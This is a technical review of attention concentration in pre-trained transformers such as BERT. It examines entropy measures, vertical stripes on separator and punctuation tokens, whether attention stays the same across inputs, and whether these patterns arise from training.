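# Peaked attention in the upper layers of pre-trained transformers, and whether it reflects learned structure that does not depend on the input

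## Attention weights, and three claims that are easily confused

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and revises those vectors layer by layer. In each layer, every token takes in information from other tokens in proportions set by attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1. In the middle and upper layers of BERT and similar models, most of the weight often falls on a few tokens with little meaning of their own, such as separators, full stops and commas. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, summarized earlier findings as showing that attention tends to focus on constant, input-independent positions. That summary combines several claims. Whether a weight is large and whether it is constant across inputs are separate questions, and neither answer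 settles whether training produced the weight.

### What a pre-trained encoder is

Most of this research examines BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained at Google on about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and Wikipedia. In the main training task, the model predicts a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens from the words on both sides. The procedure replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and leaves 10% unchanged. It doesn't mask them all because the mask symbol never appears when people later use the model. In a second task, the model predicts whether one passage followed another in the source, which is true half the time. These two tasks make up pre-training. In fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, a user adds a small output layer and trains the whole model further on a labelled task, such as telling favourable film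 reviews from hostile ones.

In an encoder, each token can attend to tokens on both sides of it. In a decoder, the type of model behind GPT-2 and LLaMA, a token can attend only to itself and the tokens to its left, which lets the model generate text. A decoder's first token is therefore the only one that all the others can attend to, whereas in an encoder this is true of every token. Results from one type do not carry over to the other without further argument.

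BERT also adds special tokens to the text, with [CLS] at the start and [SEP] at the end of each segment, so an input of two passages contains two [SEP] tokens. Devlin and colleagues used the final vector of [CLS] for next-sentence prediction and for classification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still presents this as BERT's basic recipe, though it also cites evidence that the [CLS] vector discards information that other tokens hold. [SEP] marks a boundary, and its final vector has no such use. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) points out that both special tokens are present in every input and are never masked in training.

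### From queries and keys to weights

BERT-base, the smaller of the two original sizes, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 heads in all, and represents every token by 768 numbers. A head multiplies the vector of token $i$ by three matrices of its own and obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each of length 64. The query of one token and the key of another together give a score, and the scores give the weights:

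$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $d_k = 64$ is the dimension of a key vector, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and $o_i$ is the head's output for token $i$. The softmax function converts scores to weights. It makes every weight positive and makes the weights from each token sum to 1, so a head must always attend to something, and reducing the weight on one token increases the total weight on the others.

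Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, divided the dot products of queries and keys by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they suspected that large products push the softmax into a region where gradients are extremely small, which slows learning. If the $d_k$ components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With 64 components, the standard deviation is 8, and a key that scores 8 higher than another gets nearly 3,000 times its weight. Dividing by 8 brings the standard deviation back to 1.

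The layer then joins the outputs of its 12 heads, multiplies them by one more matrix, and adds the result to the token's existing vector (the residual connection). A normalisation step rescales the sum, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, with its own residual connection and normalisation. Because the heads' outputs are added to the existing vector, a head whose output is near zero barely changes it, however large the head's attention weights are.

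### Measuring a peak

The usual measure of concentration is attention entropy, the Shannon entropy of one token's weights:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

Translation researchers were using attention entropy before the transformer existed. *Agreement-based Joint Training for Bidirectional Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) defines the attention entropy of a word to show how concentrated its links to the source sentence are. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy, which is easier to picture.

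The other common measure is the largest weight in the row. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, averaged this weight over many tokens, excluding the end-of-sentence symbol, and called the result a head's confidence. In their translation encoders, confidence exceeded 0.8 for every head that points to an adjacent word. The table gives both measures for made-up rows of 128 weights.

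| Row of 128 weights | Largest weight | Entropy (nats) | Equally weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same weight on every token | 0.008 | 4.85 | 128 |
| 0.5 on one token, the rest spread evenly | 0.5 | 3.12 | 22.5 |
| 0.9 on one token, the rest spread evenly | 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 on each of two tokens | 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 |

The uniform row has the maximum entropy, $\ln 128 = 4.85$. The row with 0.9 on one token has entropy $-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln(0.1/127) = 0.81$, nearly all of it from the 0.1 spread over the other 127 tokens. Two of the rows have the same largest weight, 0.5, but their entropies differ by a factor of more than four. A BERT head that splits its attention evenly between the two [SEP] tokens therefore looks only moderately confident by its largest weight but extremely peaked by entropy. Clark and colleagues also found BERT heads that spread their attention broadly,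 with at most 10% on any single word.

Entropies from different studies are often not comparable, because entropy depends on the length of the row. A head that spreads its attention evenly has an entropy of 2.30 nats over ten tokens and more over a longer input, so its attention looks more concentrated on short inputs. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the row's length. On the resulting scale from 0 to 1, the row with 0.9 on one token scores about 0.17.

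A single heavily attended token can also determine how concentrated attention appears. For the decoder LLaMA-8B, *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports an average entropy of 1.21 nats with the first token included and 2.61 without it, equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 3 and 14 tokens, respectively. Which measure is appropriate depends on the question. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) excluded the first token from their entropy calculations for GPT-2 because they considered attention to it uninformative. That token received 57% of all attention on average.

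Low entropy does not guarantee good predictions either. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) found that translation models concentrated their attention for nouns and spread it more widely for verbs, and that the spread for verbs had little relation to how well the model predicted the word.

### Peaked, vertical, constant

The weights of one head on one input form a square matrix. Row $i$ holds the weights that token $i$ gives, and column $j$ holds the weights that token $j$ receives. Peakedness is a property of a single row. In the vertical pattern, all rows have their largest weight in the same column, which appears as a stripe in a plot of the matrix. Input-independence is a relation between matrices and means that the head produces the same one for every text.

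Take the four-token input "[CLS] dogs bark [SEP]", with rows and columns in that order, and an invented head that links a verb with its subject:

$$A_{\text{peaked}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.91 & 0.03 & 0.03 & 0.03 \\ 0.03 & 0.03 & 0.91 & 0.03 \\ 0.03 & 0.91 & 0.03 & 0.03 \\ 0.03 & 0.03 & 0.03 & 0.91 \end{bmatrix}$$

Each row has an entropy of 0.40 nats, and the maximum for four tokens is 1.39. The peaks are in four different columns, so they don't form a vertical stripe. Their positions also depend on the text. Given "red shoes", which has no verb, each token in this head might attend to itself. BERT has heads whose largest weight depends on grammar in this way. Clark and colleagues found that in one head of layer 8, a direct object's largest weight is on its verb 86.8% of the time.

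Now suppose a head gives a little extra weight to whichever word is a noun:

$$A_{\text{vertical}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.2 & 0.2 \end{bmatrix}$$

Every row has its maximum in the "dogs" column, but the rows are nearly flat, with an entropy of 1.33 nats out of a possible 1.39. For "stop thieves", the stripe shifts one column to the right. Faint stripes like these matter in practice. An attention sink is a token that draws much attention from most others though its content does not call for it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a decoder head as having one when the first token receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average, measured on 64-token inputs. Few people would call a 64-token row peaked if it had exactly 0.3 on the first token and the rest spread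 evenly, because its entropy is 3.5 nats, equivalent to about 33 equally weighted tokens.

The last matrix belongs to a head that averages over everything:

$$A_{\text{constant}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.25 \end{bmatrix}$$

A uniform attention pattern is the same for every text of four tokens, and it has no peak or stripe. Vig and Belinkov show that a head in the lowest layer of GPT-2 spreads its attention roughly evenly, whatever the content.

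A head can be peaked and constant without being vertical. If it always attends to the previous token, its attention matrix shows a diagonal line instead of a vertical stripe. One such head, in GPT-2's fifth layer, scored 0.004 on Vig and Belinkov's measure of change across inputs, which runs from 0 to 1. These heads are common enough that "constant" should not be taken to mean "vertical". When Hassid and colleagues averaged the attention matrices of each head in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, about 90% of the averages had a diagonal pattern, and about 40% put most of their weight on [CLS] or [SEP], with some heads doing both. An average is a fixed matrix by construction, so these shares don't show that the heads themselves are constant.

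The name "vertical" comes from *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which sorted BERT's attention matrices by eye into five types. The vertical type is mainly attention to [CLS] and [SEP]. The others are diagonal, a mixture of vertical and diagonal, block (attention within one sentence of a pair), and heterogeneous, which varies with the input. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) also applies "vertical" to attention to punctuation, so the shares of vertical heads reported in different papers may not be comparable.

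In a perfect stripe, all rows are identical, so the weight depends only on the column, $\alpha_{ij} = c_j$. *The geometry of BERT* (2025) also models the pattern this way. The head's output is then $o_i = \sum_j c_j v_j$, which does not depend on $i$, so the head adds the same vector to every token of the text. That vector can still differ from one text to the next, because the values $v_j$ come from the tokens. More generally, constant weights fix only the proportions in which a head mixes the values, so its output can still vary with the text.

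Whether a head's attention is "the same for every input" also depends on what is compared. A head that always attends to the final [SEP] follows a constant rule, but its attention matrices differ position by position when texts differ in length, because the final [SEP] is at position 40 in a 40-token text and at position 128 in a 128-token one. This problem does not arise in decoders when the heavily attended token is the first, since its position is the same in every text.

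### What "learned" adds

A pattern is learned if it is absent before training and arises through training. A pattern can be constant without being learned. An untrained network's matrices start with small random numbers, so all scores lie near zero, their exponentials lie near $\exp(0) = 1$, and every weight is close to $1/n$. This near-uniform attention hardly changes with the text, but it does not come from training. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) also takes uniform attention as the typical starting point. To give one of 128 tokens a weight of 0.9, a head has to raise that token's scaled score above all the others by $\ln(0.9 \times 127/0.1)$, about 7, which is far more than the differences between scores in the untrained network.

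Clear cases of learned peaks come from decoders. Gu and colleagues trained small LLaMA-type models for 20,000 steps and saw the attention sink appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a similar rise during training in a 410-million-parameter model, sharpest in the middle and late layers. *Value Residual Learning* (2024) finds no concentrated attention in a randomly initialised model and a lot in trained ones.

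Even so, a learned pattern can build on a bias that existed before training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) shows that in a decoder the first token is a statistical outlier at initialisation. Each later token averages over the tokens before it, which reduces its variance by a factor roughly proportional to its position, while the first token has no earlier tokens to average over. The paper hypothesises that training builds on this difference. If so, training produces the peak, but the architecture determines where it forms. The argument assumes that tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so it does not apply to BERT without modification. A learned pattern also need not be useful or encode anything about language.

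For the upper layers of pre-trained encoders, the question is whether the peaks in attention rows fall on the same tokens in every row and for every input, and whether those peaks result from training. Researchers have measured concentration layer by layer, compared heads across inputs, and calculated how much a heavily attended token adds to the output. Others have followed attention through training, replaced or removed attention patterns, or tested whether the weights explain a model's predictions.

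## Measurements of how concentrated attention is, layer by layer

The basic measurements for BERT-base come from Clark and colleagues, who ran the model on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia. Each segment contained two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. They used the pre-training input format but masked no words. They then calculated the average attention each kind of token received from each of the model's 144 heads.

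### Where BERT's attention goes

In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to [SEP]. Most segments were the full 128 tokens long and contained two [SEP] tokens, so an even spread would give the pair 1/64 of the attention. The measured share is more than 32 times that.

Heads in the early layers attend most to [CLS], those in the middle layers to [SEP], and those in the deep layers to full stops and commas. Often more than half of a head's attention goes to these tokens. Clark and colleagues suggest that the model may treat full stops and commas differently because they are the most common tokens in the data apart from "the". They saw a similar pattern in the uncased version of BERT, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

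Some heads concentrate on neighbouring tokens instead. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five heads, in layers 1, 2, 3 and 6, put more than half on the next token. None of these nine heads is in layers 9 to 12. Low layers contain some strongly peaked heads, but their peaks follow the diagonal of the attention map rather than forming a stripe.

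A large share of attention on [SEP] does not by itself mean low entropy, so the separate entropy measurements by Clark and colleagues are also relevant. They found the broadest heads mainly in the lower layers, with especially high entropy in the first layer. These heads typically give at most 10% of their attention to any single word, which puts the entropy of a row of attention weights at 2.30 nats or more. Their output is roughly an average of the whole text.

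In most layers, the entropy of attention from [CLS] alone was close to the average over all tokens. In the last layer, however, it was 3.89 nats, equivalent to attention spread equally over about 49 tokens. The proposed explanation is that pre-training uses the final [CLS] vector for next-sentence prediction, so this vector has to gather information from the whole input.

An average over all tokens would hide this result because [CLS] supplies only one of 128 rows. Raising its entropy from 1 nat to 3.89 raises the head's average by just 0.02. Yet this row matters most to a classifier that reads only the final [CLS] vector. The [SEP] rows, by contrast, are more concentrated than average. In heads where attention to [SEP] is high, they give more than 90% of their attention to the two [SEP] tokens. Clark and colleagues suspect that attending to [SEP] lets a head do almost nothing, but attention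 weights alone cannot establish this, because it is a claim about the head's output.

### Sorting attention matrices by shape

An average share also doesn't show which tokens the attention comes from. If [SEP] receives half of a head's attention, every token may put half of its attention there, or half of the tokens may put all of theirs there. The full attention matrix distinguishes these cases, because the first produces a complete vertical stripe and the second a broken one.

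Kovaleva and colleagues estimated how common their five shapes are (vertical, diagonal, a mixture of the two, block and heterogeneous). They used BERT-base models they had fine-tuned on tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. They labelled about 400 attention matrices by hand, 30% of them as vertical, and trained a small image classifier on the labels. The classifier scored 0.86 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall. They then applied it to up to 1,000 examples per task.

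The share of heads with heterogeneous attention patterns ranged from 32% on MRPC, a paraphrase task, to 61% on QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing. The researchers treat these figures as an upper bound on the share of heads that could capture linguistic structure beyond adjacency and separators. In a blog summary republished by TOPBOTS, they report that a third or more of the heads simply attend to [SEP] and [CLS].

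Sun and Marasović (2021) report exact shares for all five shapes in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on five GLUE tasks and used the same classification method on 1,000 matrices.

| Task | Vertical | Vertical and diagonal | Diagonal | Block | Heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (entailment) | 27.9% | 15.2% | 7.4% | 4.5% | 45.1% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 31.8% | 14.9% | 10.2% | 3.4% | 39.8% |
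| QNLI (question and answer) | 27.9% | 15.2% | 7.4% | 4.7% | 45.1% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 17.6% | 0.0% | 6.1% | 38.5% | 37.8% |
| STS-B (similarity) | 35.5% | 1.8% | 8.2% | 4.0% | 50.4% |

The RTE and QNLI rows agree in four of five columns, and the QNLI row adds up to 100.3%, so one row may contain a copying error. The estimates are also rough, since Sun and Marasović classed 39.8% of matrices on MRPC as heterogeneous, nearly 8 percentage points more than the earlier study.

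Purely vertical matrices are a minority on every task, and vertical and mixed matrices together still make up less than half. SST-2 stands out because its inputs are single sentences, so a block covers nearly the whole matrix. The blog summary describes the block pattern as more or less uniform attention. If that holds for SST-2, more than a third of its matrices have no peak.

The stripes fall mostly on [CLS] in earlier layers and on [SEP] in later ones, a shift that Kovaleva and colleagues found on every task. They had expected fine-tuning to produce stripes on words that matter for the task, so they measured attention to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words. A few heads attended more to nouns, direct objects or negation after fine-tuning, but these weights were negligible compared with those on [CLS] and [SEP]. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) reports the same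 five shapes and also finds that vertical heads attend mostly to [SEP] and [CLS].

These results are hard to compare with Clark and colleagues' shares because the two studies counted differently. When a kind of token occurred more than once, Kovaleva and colleagues kept only the largest value. A head that gives 0.45 to each of two [SEP] tokens scores 0.45 by their method, although [SEP] receives 0.9 in total. They say [SEP] weights are higher on SST-2 than on other tasks because SST-2 inputs contain only one [SEP].

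Stripes can also be several tokens wide. In one SST-2 example from the TOPBOTS article, thick stripes in the last layers cover the final [SEP] and the punctuation just before it. *The geometry of BERT* also reports that vertical lines usually occur in small blocks.

Kovaleva and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes attention most in the last two layers on every task except QQP. In the fine-tuned models, the final-layer [CLS] token attended most to [SEP] on most tasks and to punctuation on STS-B, RTE and QNLI. This need not conflict with the entropy of 3.89 nats in pre-trained BERT, because the most attended token can still have a modest share of the attention, and fine-tuning may have changed attention in the final layer.

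### Vertical heads by depth in BERT-large

The shares above pool all 12 layers. Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, sorted heads by type and examined which layers each type occurs in. They used a version of BERT-large fine-tuned for question answering on the SQuAD dataset. The model has 384 heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers.

They described each head by 21 numbers, averaged over 1,000 SQuAD texts. Four numbers give its attention to [CLS], [SEP], commas and full stops, one gives the attention of tokens to themselves, and 16 give attention to other tokens in successive bands of distance. A clustering algorithm then sorted the heads into four groups without human labels:

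- Dense heads attend broadly, with little weight on special tokens. They make up 26.0% of the total (100 heads) and occur mainly in the first layers.
- Diagonal heads attend mostly to nearby tokens and occur in almost all layers. The paper prints their share as 25.56%, but the other three groups leave 102 heads, or 26.56%, so the printed figure is probably a slip.
- Dense-and-vertical heads combine distant tokens with special tokens. They make up 34.1% (131 heads) and occur mainly in the middle layers.
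- Vertical heads put far more weight on special tokens and punctuation than the others do. They make up 13.3% (51 heads) and occur mainly in the higher layers.

The order matches the counts for BERT-base, with broad heads near the input and vertical heads near the output. Only about one head in eight is purely vertical, which limits the claim. The features measure total attention to four kinds of token, not entropy, so a head that spreads its weight over a dozen commas could still count as vertical.

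When Guan and colleagues repeated the clustering on the pre-trained model and on versions fine-tuned for two other tasks, the four types had similar distributions across layers. The main differences were in the highest layers. The pre-trained and SQuAD models had more dense-and-vertical heads in the top layer than the other two models. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, because masked-word prediction and question answering need an output for every position, while the other two tasks use only [CLS]. So some heads in the pre-trained model's top layer still attend to tokens across the text.

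### Peaks at every depth, and upper layers that look flat

Results from other encoders show that depth alone does not determine how concentrated attention is. Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, trained translation models between English, French and German on about 486,000 sentences per language pair. Each encoder had six layers of 16 heads. They plotted all 96 heads for ten sentences per language pair and found that attention was "nearly always very peaked". In most heads, nearly all of a token's attention went to a single token.

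That observation covers the whole encoder, including the low layers, but it is based on plots, without entropies or separate figures for each layer. One or two heads are typically exceptions, spreading their attention evenly over all occurrences of the same word or word piece.

In about two thirds of the heads, runs of consecutive tokens attend to one shared token. In a plot, these runs look like a row of short vertical bars along the diagonal, which Mareček and Rosa call balusters. Longer bars often point to punctuation or a conjunction, and some heads attend almost exclusively to the punctuation at the end of the sentence. These encoders were not trained on BERT's pre-training tasks, masked-word and next-sentence prediction, so strong peaks do not require those tasks.

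Abnar and Zuidema (2020) found the opposite in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They trained a small encoder, with six layers and eight heads per layer, to predict whether the missing verb of a sentence should be singular or plural, and it was right 96% of the time. In the three sentences whose attention they plotted, the weights were almost uniform above layer 3. They suggest that the vectors of different tokens may all carry similar information by this depth.

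This is weak evidence about individual heads, because Abnar and Zuidema averaged the weights over all heads in a layer before plotting them. If each of eight heads puts all its weight on a different one of eight tokens, every head has an entropy of 0, but the average row gives 0.125 to each token and has the maximum entropy, 2.08 nats. In general, for $m$ heads with rows $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(m)}$,

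$$H\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{h=1}^{m}\alpha^{(h)}\right) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{h=1}^{m} H\left(\alpha^{(h)}\right)$$

The entropy of an average attention row is never lower than the average entropy of the individual rows. Averaging over heads can therefore make peaked attention look flat, but not the reverse. A uniform plot could come from eight heads that each attend broadly, or from eight peaked heads that focus on different positions.

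For two heads, the entropy of their averaged attention minus the average of their separate entropies is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Clark and colleagues used it to compare BERT's heads and found that heads in the same layer often have similar attention. Averaging the heads in a BERT layer should therefore flatten the peaks less than averaging heads that attend to different tokens.

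Input length also affects entropy. One of the plotted sentences was "the article on NNP large systems", where NNP stands for a proper noun. With a marker for the missing verb and the classification token, the input has about eight tokens. Even uniform attention over eight tokens has an entropy of only 2.08 nats, which would count as fairly concentrated in a 128-token Wikipedia segment.

### Low entropy on arithmetic problems

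In *Opening the Black Box*, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) computed entropy by layer for BERT-base on a task that involves no ordinary language. They fine-tuned the model on a simplified version of ListOps, a set of nested list problems such as "take the maximum of these numbers, where one of them is the minimum of another list". The model solved 95.1% of the problems.

The layers with the lowest average entropy were mostly layers 6 to 11 on two short problems, and layers 6, 10 and 11 on a longer one. Attention was broad in the last layer, where Ballout and colleagues suggest the model combines all tokens to predict the answer. The dip in entropy in the middle and upper layers, followed by a broader last layer, resembles what others found on Wikipedia text, but three problems are a very small sample.

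The peaks fell on different tokens, however. In layer 6, the numbers in each list attended to that list's operator, while in layer 10 they tended to attend to the answers of the inner lists. One problem was to find the first element of a list that contains 2, 3, the maximum of "1 5 6 1 2", then 0, then the minimum of "1 0 2". The most attended tokens in layer 10 were 2, 3, 6, 0 and 0, the elements that remain once the inner lists are solved, and the correct answer, 2, received the most attention. These peaks depend on the problem, since they would fall elsewhere in a different list.

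Ballout and colleagues also compared layers by training one at a time and leaving the others nearly unchanged. Accuracy was 86.1% when they trained layer 10 and 80.8% when they trained layer 12. This supports their view that the two layers play different roles in the task, but it does not show that low entropy is the reason.

They hid [CLS] and [SEP] in their plots and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, but they do not state whether they did the same before computing entropy. This could change the result considerably, because leaving out a single heavily attended token can more than double the entropy, as it did for LLaMA-8B. If the reported entropies include special tokens, much of the dip could come from [SEP]. Otherwise, the entropies measure how selective BERT is among the numbers and operators.

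### Stripes that disappear in sums over many texts

*Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (Halevi, Tzach and colleagues, 2025) examines a pre-trained 12-layer BERT on ordinary text, using inputs of 128 tokens, and shows how averaging over inputs can mislead. For a single text, attention in the first layers is dispersed. In the last layers, it forms columns on full stops and commas, and nearly all heads have similar attention matrices.

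Halevi and colleagues also measured how sharply the columns stand out in one head of the last layer. They divided the attention by its largest value and summed the columns for 2,000 texts. The totals had a wide gap around 0.3, which they used as the threshold between heavily attended columns and the rest, but they did not report entropies. The result fits the earlier finding that deep heads attend more to full stops and commas.

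When Halevi and colleagues added up the attention matrices of many texts, the columns disappeared and a diagonal remained. This happens because punctuation occurs at different positions in different texts, while a token's distance from its neighbours is always the same. Suppose every text has a full stop that receives 0.5 from every token and is equally likely to be at any of 128 positions. In the average matrix, it adds only about 0.004 to each column. A diagonal with a weight of 0.05 keeps its full value and appears nearly 13 times as strong. Halevi and colleagues attribute the diagonal in their sums to weak weights like these, which accumulate from text to text.

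The same effect matters for interpreting the diagonal patterns that Hassid and colleagues found in RoBERTa's averaged attention matrices. Averaging preserves a stripe on [CLS], which always comes first, but can erase stripes on punctuation, whose position varies. The averages therefore cannot show how peaked attention is in RoBERTa's upper layers on a single text.

The evidence for the middle layers is less clear. Halevi and colleagues describe attention in the seventh layer as concentrated along the diagonal, whereas in the Wikipedia counts, more than half of it falls on [SEP] at that depth. They base their description on plots and do not report the share of attention that each type of token receives. Their printed example input is a single passage with one [SEP] at the end, so a stripe showing attention to [SEP] would lie on the edge of the plot and be easy to miss.

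All of these layer-by-layer results for pre-trained encoders come from BERT-base and BERT-large. Later encoders such as RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ModernBERT differ in training or architecture, so their layers need to be measured separately. For BERT on English text, the data indicate that many heads in the middle and upper layers put most of their attention on separators and punctuation, while the heads with the broadest attention are mostly near the input. They do not show concentration rising steadily up to the last layer, where [CLS] attends broadly before fine-tuning.

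## Comparisons across inputs: does a head do the same thing whatever the text?

An average over a thousand texts cannot show whether a head puts its weight in the same places each time. A head that gives [SEP] half of its attention on average might do so in every text, or it might give [SEP] all of its attention in half of the texts and none in the rest. Researchers distinguish these cases by measuring how far each text's attention matrix is from the head's mean matrix.

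### Two measures of change

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, compute two such measures for decoders. Take $N$ texts of equal length $T$, let $\alpha^{(n)}_{ij}$ be a head's weight from token $i$ to token $j$ in text $n$, and let $\bar\alpha_{ij}$ be the mean of that weight over the texts. One measure is the variance around the mean matrix:

$$s_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{(N-1)\,T^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i,j}\left(\alpha^{(n)}_{ij}-\bar\alpha_{ij}\right)^2$$

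The other uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero only when the two are identical. It compares each row with the corresponding mean row:

$$s_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{N\,T}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i,j}\alpha^{(n)}_{ij}\,\ln\frac{\alpha^{(n)}_{ij}}{\bar\alpha_{ij}}$$

The KL measure has a simple meaning in terms of entropy. For a single row $i$, the logarithm of the ratio splits into two terms. In the second term, averaging $\alpha^{(n)}_{ij}$ over the texts gives $\bar\alpha_{ij}$, so

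$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n,j}\alpha^{(n)}_{ij}\ln\alpha^{(n)}_{ij}-\sum_{j}\bar\alpha_{ij}\ln\bar\alpha_{ij} \;=\; H(\bar\alpha_i)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}H\!\left(\alpha^{(n)}_i\right)$$

This is the entropy of the mean row minus the mean entropy of the rows, which is at most $\ln N$ for $N$ texts. Averaging attention over heads instead of texts produces the same kind of difference.

Suppose a token's row is (0.9, 0.1) in one text and (0.1, 0.9) in another. Each row has an entropy of 0.325 nats. The mean row is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693 nats, so the KL measure is 0.37 nats. If the row is (0.9, 0.1) in both texts, the mean row is also (0.9, 0.1) and the measure is 0.

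A head with diffuse attention has low variance across inputs almost by construction, however much its attention moves. Variance here is the average squared distance of a row from its mean. It equals the average sum of squared weights minus the sum of squares of the mean row, so it cannot exceed the average sum of squared weights. That sum is 0.01 for a row spread evenly over 100 tokens and at least 0.81 for a row with 0.9 on one token.

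Given two texts of 128 tokens, a peaked head might put all its weight on one token in the first text and on a different token in the second. A diffuse head might spread its weight evenly over half of the tokens in the first text and over the other half in the second. Both heads have changed completely, and both have a KL measure of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the variance of the peaked head is 64 times as large. Low variance is therefore good evidence of constancy only in a peaked head. Li and colleagues note that their variance score depends on how concentrated the attention is.

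### Position, token type and content

Both measures compare matrices position by position, so they give zero only to a head whose weights depend on position alone. Li and colleagues write a purely positional pattern for a decoder as

$$P_{ij}=\frac{\exp(a_j+r_{i-j})}{\sum_{k\le i}\exp(a_k+r_{i-k})}\qquad (j\le i)$$

where $a_j$ is a preference for position $j$ and $r_{i-j}$ is a preference for a distance. A large $a_1$ produces a stripe on the first token, and a large $r_1$ produces a diagonal line on the previous token. When they fitted this formula to the mean matrices of all 144 heads in a small decoder, 118 came within their tolerance of 0.2 nats per row. That does not mean that 118 heads ignore the text, because a mean matrix has already averaged out most differences between texts.

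A head can also follow a constant rule about a type of token, such as "attend to [SEP]" or "attend to full stops", in which case its matrix changes when the token moves. Suppose a BERT head gives 0.9 of its attention to the [SEP] between two passages and spreads the rest evenly over the other 127 tokens. If that [SEP] is at position 50 in one text and at position 70 in another, the KL measure is 0.62 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two texts. Adding up the weights by token type before comparing the texts reduces the measure to 0, because in both texts the head gives 0.9 to the middle [SEP] and 0.1 to everything else.

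The remaining possibility is that attention depends on content, meaning what the words are and how they relate. If a head links an object to its verb, its attention pattern changes under both comparisons. The line between token type and content is not sharp. Even a rule about types, such as "attend to nouns", can depend on content, because whether "bark" is a noun depends on the sentence.

Experiments could in principle separate the three. Replacing every word while leaving the separators and punctuation where they are would change only the content. Moving the separators as well would show whether attention follows them or stays at the same positions. The available studies make coarser comparisons, and most use decoders.

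### Variability in GPT-2

Vig and Belinkov wanted to know which heads in GPT-2 small respond to content. They considered using variance and rejected it because many heads that are sensitive to content give most tokens weights near zero, which makes their variance very low. Their alternative adds up absolute differences from the mean:

$$\text{Variability}=\frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}\left|\alpha_{ij}(x)-\bar\alpha_{ij}\right|}{2\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

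Here $x$ runs over the sentences. The analysis used only the first ten tokens of each sentence, so that every position had enough data. The table applies the three measures to made-up rows from two texts. The variance column is not divided by $T^2$. With only two texts, variability cannot exceed 0.5.

| One row in two texts | Variance, summed over the row | KL measure (nats) | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
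| (0.9, 0.1), then (0.1, 0.9) | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| All on one token, then all on another | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Evenly over 64 tokens, then over the other 64 | 0.016 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on a [SEP] that moves | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 on the previous token both times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Variability does not treat diffuse heads as constant, but it shares the difficulty with separators that move.

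Vig and Belinkov found that many heads in GPT-2's initial layers depend on position, such as one in the lowest layer where tokens mostly attend to themselves. Several heads in deeper layers depend on very specific content. One head in the eleventh layer links acronyms to the phrases they stand for, and one in the last layer links commas to the place names before them.

Entropy does not separate heads whose attention varies with the text from heads whose attention stays nearly the same. The previous-token head, with a variability of 0.004, is peaked, but so is a sixth-layer head that attends to words in repeated phrases. That head's mean entropy is 0.41 nats, one of the lowest in the model, yet its attention must depend on the text because repeated phrases occur in different places. Its attention also spans 14.2 tokens on average, the longest span of any head.

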